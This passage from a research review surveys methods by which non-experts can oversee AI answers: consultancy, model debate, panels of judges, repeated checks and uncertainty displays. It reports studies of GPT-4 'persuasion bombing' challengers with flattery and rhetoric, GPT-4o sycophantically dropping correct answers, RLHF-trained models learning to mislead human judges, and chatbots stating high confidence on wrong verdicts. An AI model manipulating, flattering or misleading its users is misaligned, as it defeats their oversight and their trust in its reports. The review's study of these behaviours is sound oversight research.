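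Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome the model's wrong answer. In 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. So cross-examination sometimes works, but it depends partly on the model contradicting itself, which a model with a consistent false belief may not do.

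People who read the arguments for both sides did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so the arguments may have helped where help mattered most. But this result was exploratory, and there was no significant improvement overall.

**Researching the answer.** For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

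The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds a small group who did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

| How people reached an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4 | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and its research questions, then research | 73% |
| Research only (10 people) | 73% |

After sixteen hours of research each, participants did no better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers. The ten people who worked without AI scored from 50% to 90%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment. Some people are evidently good at this kind of research, and reading GPT-4's answer first may have held others back, but ten people are too few to be sure.

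These results fit a wider pattern found in a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Recchia and colleagues cite. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

GPT-4's research questions were mediocre. For example, when participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry," GPT-4 sensibly suggested looking up the two words that differed. But it also suggested looking for a better translation than either, which would not help anyone choose between them. Experts reviewed its suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly, and thought 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure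 was 55%.

In the first wave of 67 participants, those who received the suggestions did slightly worse than the others (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, whose 39 participants earned $15 for each right answer. The money may have made them more careful, but the second wave also had different instructions and fewer people.

### When finding nothing counts as confirmation

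Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research, even on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions, so they noticed some sign of the errors.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants' written explanations show how it happened. One who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay evidence wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another found nothing that specifically disputed GPT-4's answer about a medical condition and concluded that the answer must be correct.

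Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer, but only to the extent that the search would have found one if the answer had been wrong. Suppose that GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, so the odds start at 3 to 1. Let $c$ be the chance that research into a wrong answer turns up a contradiction, and suppose that research into a right answer never does. After a search that finds nothing, the odds that the answer is right are

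$$\frac{3}{1-c}$$

If a search turns up no contradiction, an expert who would find an existing one 80% of the time can raise their confidence from 75% to 94%. A non-expert who would find it 10% of the time should go up to only 77%. But the non-expert's search feels just as thorough, and people who don't know a subject have little idea how low their chance of finding a contradiction is.

A wrong answer also usually contains many true statements. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the reasoning. The tenant could easily do the same after reading several websites which confirm that landlords must provide heating and that tenants can sometimes withhold rent. Those websites may all leave out what happens to a tenant who never complained in writing. Searching for cases where tenants lost with this defence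 would be more likely to reveal the problem, although the experiment didn't test that approach.

One participant gave a better reason for siding with GPT-4, saying that "more often than not, AI is correct". That justifies about 75% confidence, but not becoming more confident after an inconclusive search.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Much of GPT-4's training data came from the web, so web pages may also mislead people on the questions it got wrong. In that case, someone who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answer might also have become more confident in the wrong answer.

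Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods and two-choice questions, and write that their results are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. Expert judges or stronger methods might do better. Both models date from 2023 and are now outdated. A current model would answer far more of these questions correctly and would probably suggest better research. But with fewer errors to catch, a non-expert would find it harder to do better than simply copying its answers.

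### Arguing with the model

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which management consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When they questioned GPT-4's suggestions, it usually defended them. At first it added supporting statistics. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept the same conclusion. After that it used an even wider mix of appeals to logic, to its own credibility and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions that GPT-4 also produced large volumes of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested.

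Accounts of the study give different figures for its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, Walsh reports 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's output, and Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports 132 attempts at validation. Most likely, 72 of the 244 consultants challenged GPT-4 a total of 132 times, but none of these accounts confirms this. If so, about seven in ten consultants never challenged GPT-4, which may be a bigger problem for oversight than how it replied to those who did.

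Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business task may have no correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because if GPT-4's recommendation was defensible, it was reasonable for it to give further arguments when asked. Walsh reports how GPT-4 replied but not how often consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence of the model's behaviour than of its effect on people.

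Later experiments found the opposite problem, in which models abandon right answers because a user objects. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, with three rounds of objections to each answer. Its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 93.5% when the objections favoured the right answer, and fell from 55.9% to 27.3% when they favoured a wrong one. GPT-4o therefore gave up about 85% of its wrong answers under correct objections and 51% of its right answers under misleading ones.

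Given these rates, a concession from GPT-4o is only weak evidence that the objection is right, because it raises the odds by a factor of about 1.7. A tenant who tells the agent "I'm sure I don't owe anything" and receives an apology and a new draft has learned almost nothing about the law.

The form of an objection also affects whether a model changes its answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that one type of casual objection changed models' answers 84.5% of the time on average, while a full rebuttal with reasons changed them 56.1% of the time. Models were also generally more likely to accept an objection in conversation than when they compared both answers side by side. GPT-4.1 accepted it 36.2% of the time in conversation and 26.5% side by side, although GPT-4o mini showed the reverse pattern. The tenant could therefore paste both arguments into a new conversation, without saying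 which is theirs, and ask which is stronger. That removes some of the pressure to agree with the tenant, but the tenant still can't check the model's legal judgement.

The BCG study recommends checking facts outside the chat. This avoids both problems, since a court's website shows the same text whether or not the user argues. It works best for open and laborious claims. When Recchia and colleagues' participants checked expert claims outside the chat, it made them more confident in wrong answers.

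### Training that rewards convincing answers

Mitchell and colleagues warned that training on people's approval could favour answers that merely seem right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether models learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained small models on QuALITY questions and programming problems, using stand-ins for human approval as the reward. People then had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on the QuALITY questions and 18 on the programs.

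The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models were far weaker than current ones and developers have since changed their training methods. Many now reward models for passing automatic tests or reaching known answers, which reduces the incentive to be merely convincing. Developers can do this for a program or a sum, but it is much harder for a legal argument, because someone still has to judge its quality.

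Later work found a similar trade-off on a much larger scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers 19 models and more than 91,000 political conversations, in which the researchers checked 466,769 factual claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary assistants, because the researchers set out to make models persuasive and measured changes in political opinion rather than people's ability to find errors.

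In the original definition of open consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues credit to Roger (2024), developers train the consultant to convince the judge. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4 without this extra training. Their participants therefore faced an easier version of the test, but still did no better than people who copied every answer.

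## Debate between models and panels of lay judges

A model that argues only for its own answer is unlikely to point out the weakest step in it, so in a debate a second model does this. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. A judge who could not have found a flaw alone may recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

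The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave to experiments. What they prove concerns an idealised debate, with an efficient computer program as the judge. If the judge $H$ sees only a question $q$ and an answer $x$, a wrong answer can win as long as its flaw stays hidden. If an opponent may add a reply $y$, the first model is sure to win only if

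$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that the judge accepts its answer whatever the opponent replies. Each further round adds another layer. With enough rounds and perfect debaters, the judge can settle problems that are probably far too hard to settle by checking answers directly.

For example, suppose one model gives a total for the trader's 1,024 receipts, along with subtotals for the first and second half. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the opposing model identifies which. The first model then splits that half in two, and so on. After ten rounds, only one receipt is in dispute, and the trader can look at it. Until then, the trader only has to add two numbers at a time. Few arguments divide this neatly, though, and the method fails if the judge can't check the final disputed fact.

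### A debate about unpaid rent

Suppose the tenant asks two models whether the broken heating excuses the unpaid rent. The law in this example is invented.

| Step | Argument | What the tenant can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first model argues that it does, and cites a decision in which a tenant without heating kept the flat. | The decision exists, and that tenant won. |
| 2 | The second model replies that the earlier tenant had complained in writing, while this one only phoned. | The decision mentions a letter. |
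| 3 | The first model points out that the state's housing law requires "notice" and doesn't mention writing. | The law uses that word. |
| 4 | The second model cites clause 14 of the lease, under which all notices must be in writing. | The clause is in the lease. |
| 5 | The first model cites another section of the law, which cancels lease terms that weaken a tenant's right to repairs. | The section exists, but whether it covers clause 14 is an expert claim. |

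The tenant might well have changed sides after every step. Irving and colleagues therefore let a debate continue until one model can find no reply that it predicts will change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure much earlier. The debate also follows a single line of argument, so the tenant reads five short statements instead of a survey of housing law.

In this example, the debate leaves the case unsettled but replaces "Do I have a defence?" with "Does this section cancel clause 14?", a question a legal aid lawyer could answer much faster.

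A judge may also respond to how a model argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

### From hidden texts to general knowledge

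In early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that such judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges under these conditions, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate without a hidden text, it did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages. Such quotes would help a tenant who has no time to read a long decision, but not one who has read it and doesn't understand it.

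Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people and no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as nuclear fusion, mirror life and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and concluded they were not viable.

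Each participant chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Participants could not look anything up. In the consultancy condition, Opus argued for one assigned statement, which was false about half the time, and participants could question Opus.

| | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
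|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 58% → 68% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57% → 73% |

Debate corrected almost five times as many people as it misled, and the improvement was statistically significant. Consultancy misled slightly more people than it corrected, but raised confidence more than debate did.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is still very low, since guessing would give 50%. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The evidence that debate moved people towards the truth is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended up more accurate than chance.

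The low starting accuracy is partly due to the study's design. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of each group to begin with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and randomly dropped some responses where the groups were uneven. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with the false belief, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading the true side's case. Among the others, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. A group with fewer false beliefs would probably gain less from debate.

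Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was also not reliably better than chance, though it suggests that what people learn from a debate may carry over to related questions.

Among participants who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate, 74.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of everyone in the combined sample that Carro and colleagues used for this analysis. A judge who still feels unsure after a debate therefore has a good reason to ask someone else.

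### Panels of three

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several lay judges would do better than one. They sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. They also tried weighting each vote by the voter's confidence. If two people choose one statement with confidence of 40 and 45, and a third chooses the other with 90, the third person's choice wins by 90 to 85. Weighted voting was right in 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% after it. After the debate, it was right in only two more groups than simple voting.

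Panels help for a simple statistical reason. If three judges are each right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3a^2 - 2a^3$$

In the study by Carro and colleagues, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. From this, the formula predicts that a panel's majority will be right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the simple majority achieved. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the formula predicts that the majority will do worse, at 35%. Even with weighted voting, panels in which most members began with the false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the other panels.

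Discussing a debate with others did not make lay judges more accurate. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. If the tenant asks two friends to read a debate, it is probably better to collect their verdicts separately.

### The missing comparison

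Participants could not simply accept a leading model's own answer, because Carro and colleagues assigned Opus its positions. The researchers did not report how often Opus would have chosen the true statement itself. Results from the weaker models they tested as judges suggest that accepting a model's answer would have worked much better than debate. Before any debate, and without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 84.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 92.9%. All the AI judges, including some very small ones, averaged 79.6%, well above the best human panels.

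Debate helped these AI judges little. GPT-5.2 improved to 90.4%, but the four other commercial models showed no reliable change, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the commercial models had little room to improve because they already knew most of the answers.

Recchia and colleagues found the same difficulty with open consultancy, where lay people could not beat the model whose answers they were reviewing. The tenant who wants the right answer today should not expect to get it more often by judging a debate than by asking a good model directly. A defender of debate could fairly reply that the method is meant for questions on which nobody knows whether to trust the model's own answer, perhaps because the model might deliberately mislead people, and that copying the answer doesn't help in those cases.

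The ban on looking things up also matters. In one debate, the model defending the true statement mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while its opponent argued that no such aircraft functionally existed. A quick search could have settled this. Debate may be more useful for finding facts that can be checked this way than for producing a verdict, although the experiment didn't test that use.

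### Repeated checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, examine when a person can accept a claim by checking parts of it. They borrow from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Their verifier is a person who makes mistakes, so the method needs two numbers. One is $q$, the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. The other is $c$, the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every badly performed check passes a false claim, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

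$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. A false claim passes all $n$ checks with probability at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$. A true claim passes them all with probability at least $c^n$ if the model always supplies the evidence requested.

Suppose the agent has entered 100 receipts in the trader's accounts, and the trader wants at most a 5% chance of accepting accounts with 20 or more wrong entries. The trader picks an entry at random each time and compares it with the receipt. If at least 20 entries are wrong, a comparison done correctly fails to find an error at most 80% of the time, so $q = 0.8$.

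| Comparisons done correctly ($c$) | Checks needed | Chance of accepting 20 wrong entries | Chance of accepting flawless accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14 | At most 4.6% | At least 87% |
| 90% | 16 | At most 4.2% | At least 19% |

A somewhat careless trader can still keep bad accounts out but might reject most good ones. More checks make this worse because each is another chance to make a mistake, so small, easy checks are valuable even if each covers little.

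The trader also has to choose which entries to check, since an agent that chose them could avoid the wrong ones. Asking the agent to explain an entry may show the trader where to look, but doesn't count as a check. Random checks are a poor way to find a single mistake among 100 items, and checking every item once is quicker. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who performs 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random checks in a row that find no error to rule out one mistake at the 5% level.

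Like reconciliation, these checks can't reveal that the accounts wrongly deduct the full cost of the workbench this year. For that error $q = 1$, so passing any number of checks is no evidence against it.

### Why shared errors spoil the calculation

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the limits on error hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The checks don't have to be independent, but the condition fails when the same cause makes several of them go wrong.

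Suppose the trader asks a series of models whether a tax claim is right, and each model accepts false claims half the time. The table shows how often a false claim would survive under three assumptions.

| Models that have accepted it | Independent errors | A fifth of false claims fool every model | All models make the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 50% |
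| 5 | 3% | 21% | 50% |

Each model is equally accurate in all three columns. In the middle column, though, if one model accepts a false claim, the next has a 62.5% chance of accepting it too, so the 50% limit no longer holds. Models trained on the same misleading web pages could easily share errors like this. A person can also repeat an error. For example, a trader who misunderstands what counts as a business expense will make the same mistake at every check.

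Carro and colleagues' results with AI panels are consistent with this. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve panels of seven copies. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models alone.

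### Asking a second model

Anyone can set up a small debate by giving an agent's answer to a second model and asking what is wrong with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a similar setup on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

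In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, largely because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The score gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds rarely changed the verdict.

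The evidence covers only five combinations, and the judges were AI models working on problems with definite answers. But the two conditions suggest how the tenant should proceed. A good model probably knows more housing law than the tenant, which meets the first condition. To meet the second, the tenant has to check the objection rather than just read it.

The tenant could give the filing, the lease and the cited decisions to a model from another company, in a new conversation, and ask whether the argument is right. The tenant should ask for the strongest case against it only after that. A model told to argue the other side will object even to a sound filing, so an objection alone means little. Elasky and colleagues' critics, by contrast, were free to agree. For each objection, the tenant can ask which fact or sentence it depends on, then look for it in the lease or the decision. One round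 of objections is probably enough.

The value of the second model's approval depends on how hard the question is. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. By the odds formula for approvals, that lowers the odds of error by 78%. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Newer models would do better on both tests, but the tenant has no easy way to know how hard a point of eviction law is for the model checking it.

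## Showing uncertainty to non-experts

Software can estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong and show the estimate to the user. Developers have tried showing it with phrases such as "I'm not sure", percentages and coloured words. A good display would make people look harder at the answers most likely to be wrong, so that they catch more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the correct ones.

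### Where the estimate comes from

One source of uncertainty estimates is the probability a language model gives each possible next word. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that when large models chose between lettered options, these probabilities roughly matched how often the options were right.

In ordinary text, the probabilities also reflect how many ways there are to say the same thing. The tenant's filing could state that the heating "failed", "broke" or "stopped working", and each wording might have a low probability even though none is an error. A false sentence can also consist entirely of likely words.

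Software can instead ask the model to state its confidence. This method works with any chatbot, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found it less accurate than reading the model's probabilities.

Stated confidence may be least reliable where the law has changed. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 on each. The chatbots got 80% to 100% right on basic questions about forming a contract. On ten cases involving a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1, and it gave 19 wrong verdicts with a confidence of at least 9, compared with nine for Perplexity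 and four for ChatGPT.

John and colleagues suggest that older court decisions outweigh the newer law in the chatbots' training data, but they could not confirm this with their test. They also told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the confidence the chatbots stated.

Another method is to ask the agent the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. This can expose guesses, which tend to vary, but not an error the agent repeats every time.

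Developers can also train a separate model to predict errors, or use one to score answers, as in Cho and Sun's rule for releasing answers without review. A separate model can learn from people's past corrections, but somebody has to collect them first.

### Calibration and the one wrong answer

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

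$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share that are right. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero.

A calibrated display may still fail to flag wrong answers. How well it flags them depends on *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

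Suppose nine of the ten claims in the tenant's filing are right. The wrong claim is that a phone call to the landlord counts as notice, and the whole defence depends on it. The table shows three ways an agent might mark the claims.

| Confidence shown | Calibration error | Discrimination | Claims to check, starting with the least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 | Up to ten |
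| 100% on five right claims, 80% on the other five | 0 | 0.78 | Up to five |
| 80% on the nine right claims, 60% on the wrong one | 0.24 | 1 | One |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the tenant find the error. The third is badly calibrated, with an error of $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, but its display points the tenant to the claim that is wrong. Discrimination matters more than calibration for a supervisor who has time to check only one or two claims.

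Models can often distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones better than their users can. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 Americans read a model's explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. On a measure of how well such estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, people scored about 0.6 when they read the model's usual explanations, while the model's word probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The word probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

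### Hedges

The simplest way to convey uncertainty is in words. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

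The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This analysis simulates a system that always matches its wording to its confidence, but no participant used such a system.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact ranking may not hold.

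Whether a hedge is in the first person seems to matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which 404 American adults, most of them using an AI that was wrong half the time, answered yes-or-no medical questions. "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

People whose AI never hedged rejected 33.0% of its wrong answers and 11.5% of its right ones. When the AI hedged in the first person, people rejected 52.0% of the wrong answers and 10.8% of the right ones. This is one of the few displays that led people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But the comparison was exploratory. People in the hedging group also rejected more of the wrong answers that came without a hedge (43.6%), so occasional hedges may have made them more careful in general.

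A group without AI got 64.7% of the same questions right, better than any group that saw the AI's wrong answers, hedged or not. About 93% of the group without AI reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of people who had unhedged AI answers. Hedges therefore restored only some of the checking that was lost when people had AI answers. They also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges).

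### Highlighted words and separate scores

Highlighting marks the uncertain parts of an answer. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three flawed pieces of AI-written code to correct, with ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights. In another, the software highlighted the words with the lowest probability. In the third, it highlighted the words that a separate model expected programmers to change.

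Low-probability highlights did not help programmers. They took 9.6 minutes on average, about the same as without highlights, and passed 30% of the tests, compared with 38% without highlights. With highlights from the separate model, they took 8.6 minutes and passed 50%, but only the difference in time between the two kinds of highlights was clearly reliable.

The separate model also had an unusual advantage because Vasconcelos and colleagues built it from the changes nine other programmers had made to the same code. Its highlights therefore came close to a colleague's notes on the answer. An equivalent for the tenant would mark the sentences that housing lawyers usually rewrite, and building it would require a large collection of lawyers' corrections.

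Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 lay people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a second saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

Marking words in red made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the many unmarked words looked as if someone had checked them. Scores for each step did not increase agreement, but people who saw them searched less and opened fewer links, so the scores seem to have replaced checking instead of prompting it. No display reliably improved accuracy. Each display used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so any differences between them could come from the level of detail, the quality of the estimate, or both.

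### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources give people a way to resolve uncertainty, though they don't measure it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The AI was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

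Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without an explanation, links increased acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and reduced acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they were right on 37.0% of the questions the AI had got wrong, compared with 24.2% when they did not. More careful people probably open more links, so the links may not explain all of this difference.

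Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, but only 16.7% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. This could particularly help lay supervisors, who often need no expertise to see that two sentences conflict. For example, the tenant could notice that the filing gives two dates for the same phone call.

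Most people still accepted the contradictory answers, and only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction. The links were also unusually good, since they led to real, mostly accurate pages with facts anyone could understand. Most court decisions are harder to understand.

### A plain disclaimer against cleverer designs

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies with ordinary AI advice. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The second group saw advice with improbable words highlighted. The third group's advice gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

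The table compares this experiment with the tests of hedges and sources. The last column uses the odds formula for approvals to show how a person's acceptance of an answer changes the odds that it is wrong.

| Task and display | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Change in odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, no hedge | 33.0% | 11.5% | −24% |
| Medical questions, "I'm not sure, but" | 52.0% | 10.8% | −46% |
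| Factual questions, answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% | +16% |
| Factual questions, explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | +6% |
| Factual questions, links | 31.8% | 26.6% | −7% |
| Factual questions, explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | −4% |
| Logic questions, ordinary advice | 44% | 34% | −15% |
| Logic questions, disclaimer | 56% | 29% | −38% |
| Logic questions, highlighted words | 62% | 48% | −27% |
| Logic questions, unstated answer | 63% | 42% | −36% |

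Comparisons are fair only within the same task. Kim and colleagues, for example, chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why accepting an answer could raise the odds of error. The rates for logic questions cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

On the logic questions, highlighting and unstated answers made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seemed to reject more right advice. Only the disclaimer reliably improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, and no remedy did so on the bean questions.

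The disclaimer was identical on right and wrong advice, so it didn't indicate which advice was wrong. It could work only by prompting people to think again. That can help with a logic question, which includes everything needed to solve it, but a tenant thinking again about an unfamiliar statute has much less information to work from. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

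People spent significantly longer on the more demanding designs, which added highlights or left the answer unstated. They rated all three remedies less helpful than ordinary advice, and they also rated the highlighted advice less accurate.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Other designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. One design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the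 AI's confidence.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The published averages imply that people also rejected correct suggestions more often with the forcing designs, about 33% of the time compared with 28%. Overall accuracy was almost the same (56% and 57%) because the AI was usually right. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. People without any AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs.

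Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to prefer the designs with which they did worst when the AI was wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that people who already enjoy effortful thinking got most of the benefit. It also quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such friction but other users to abandon products that impose it.

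Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

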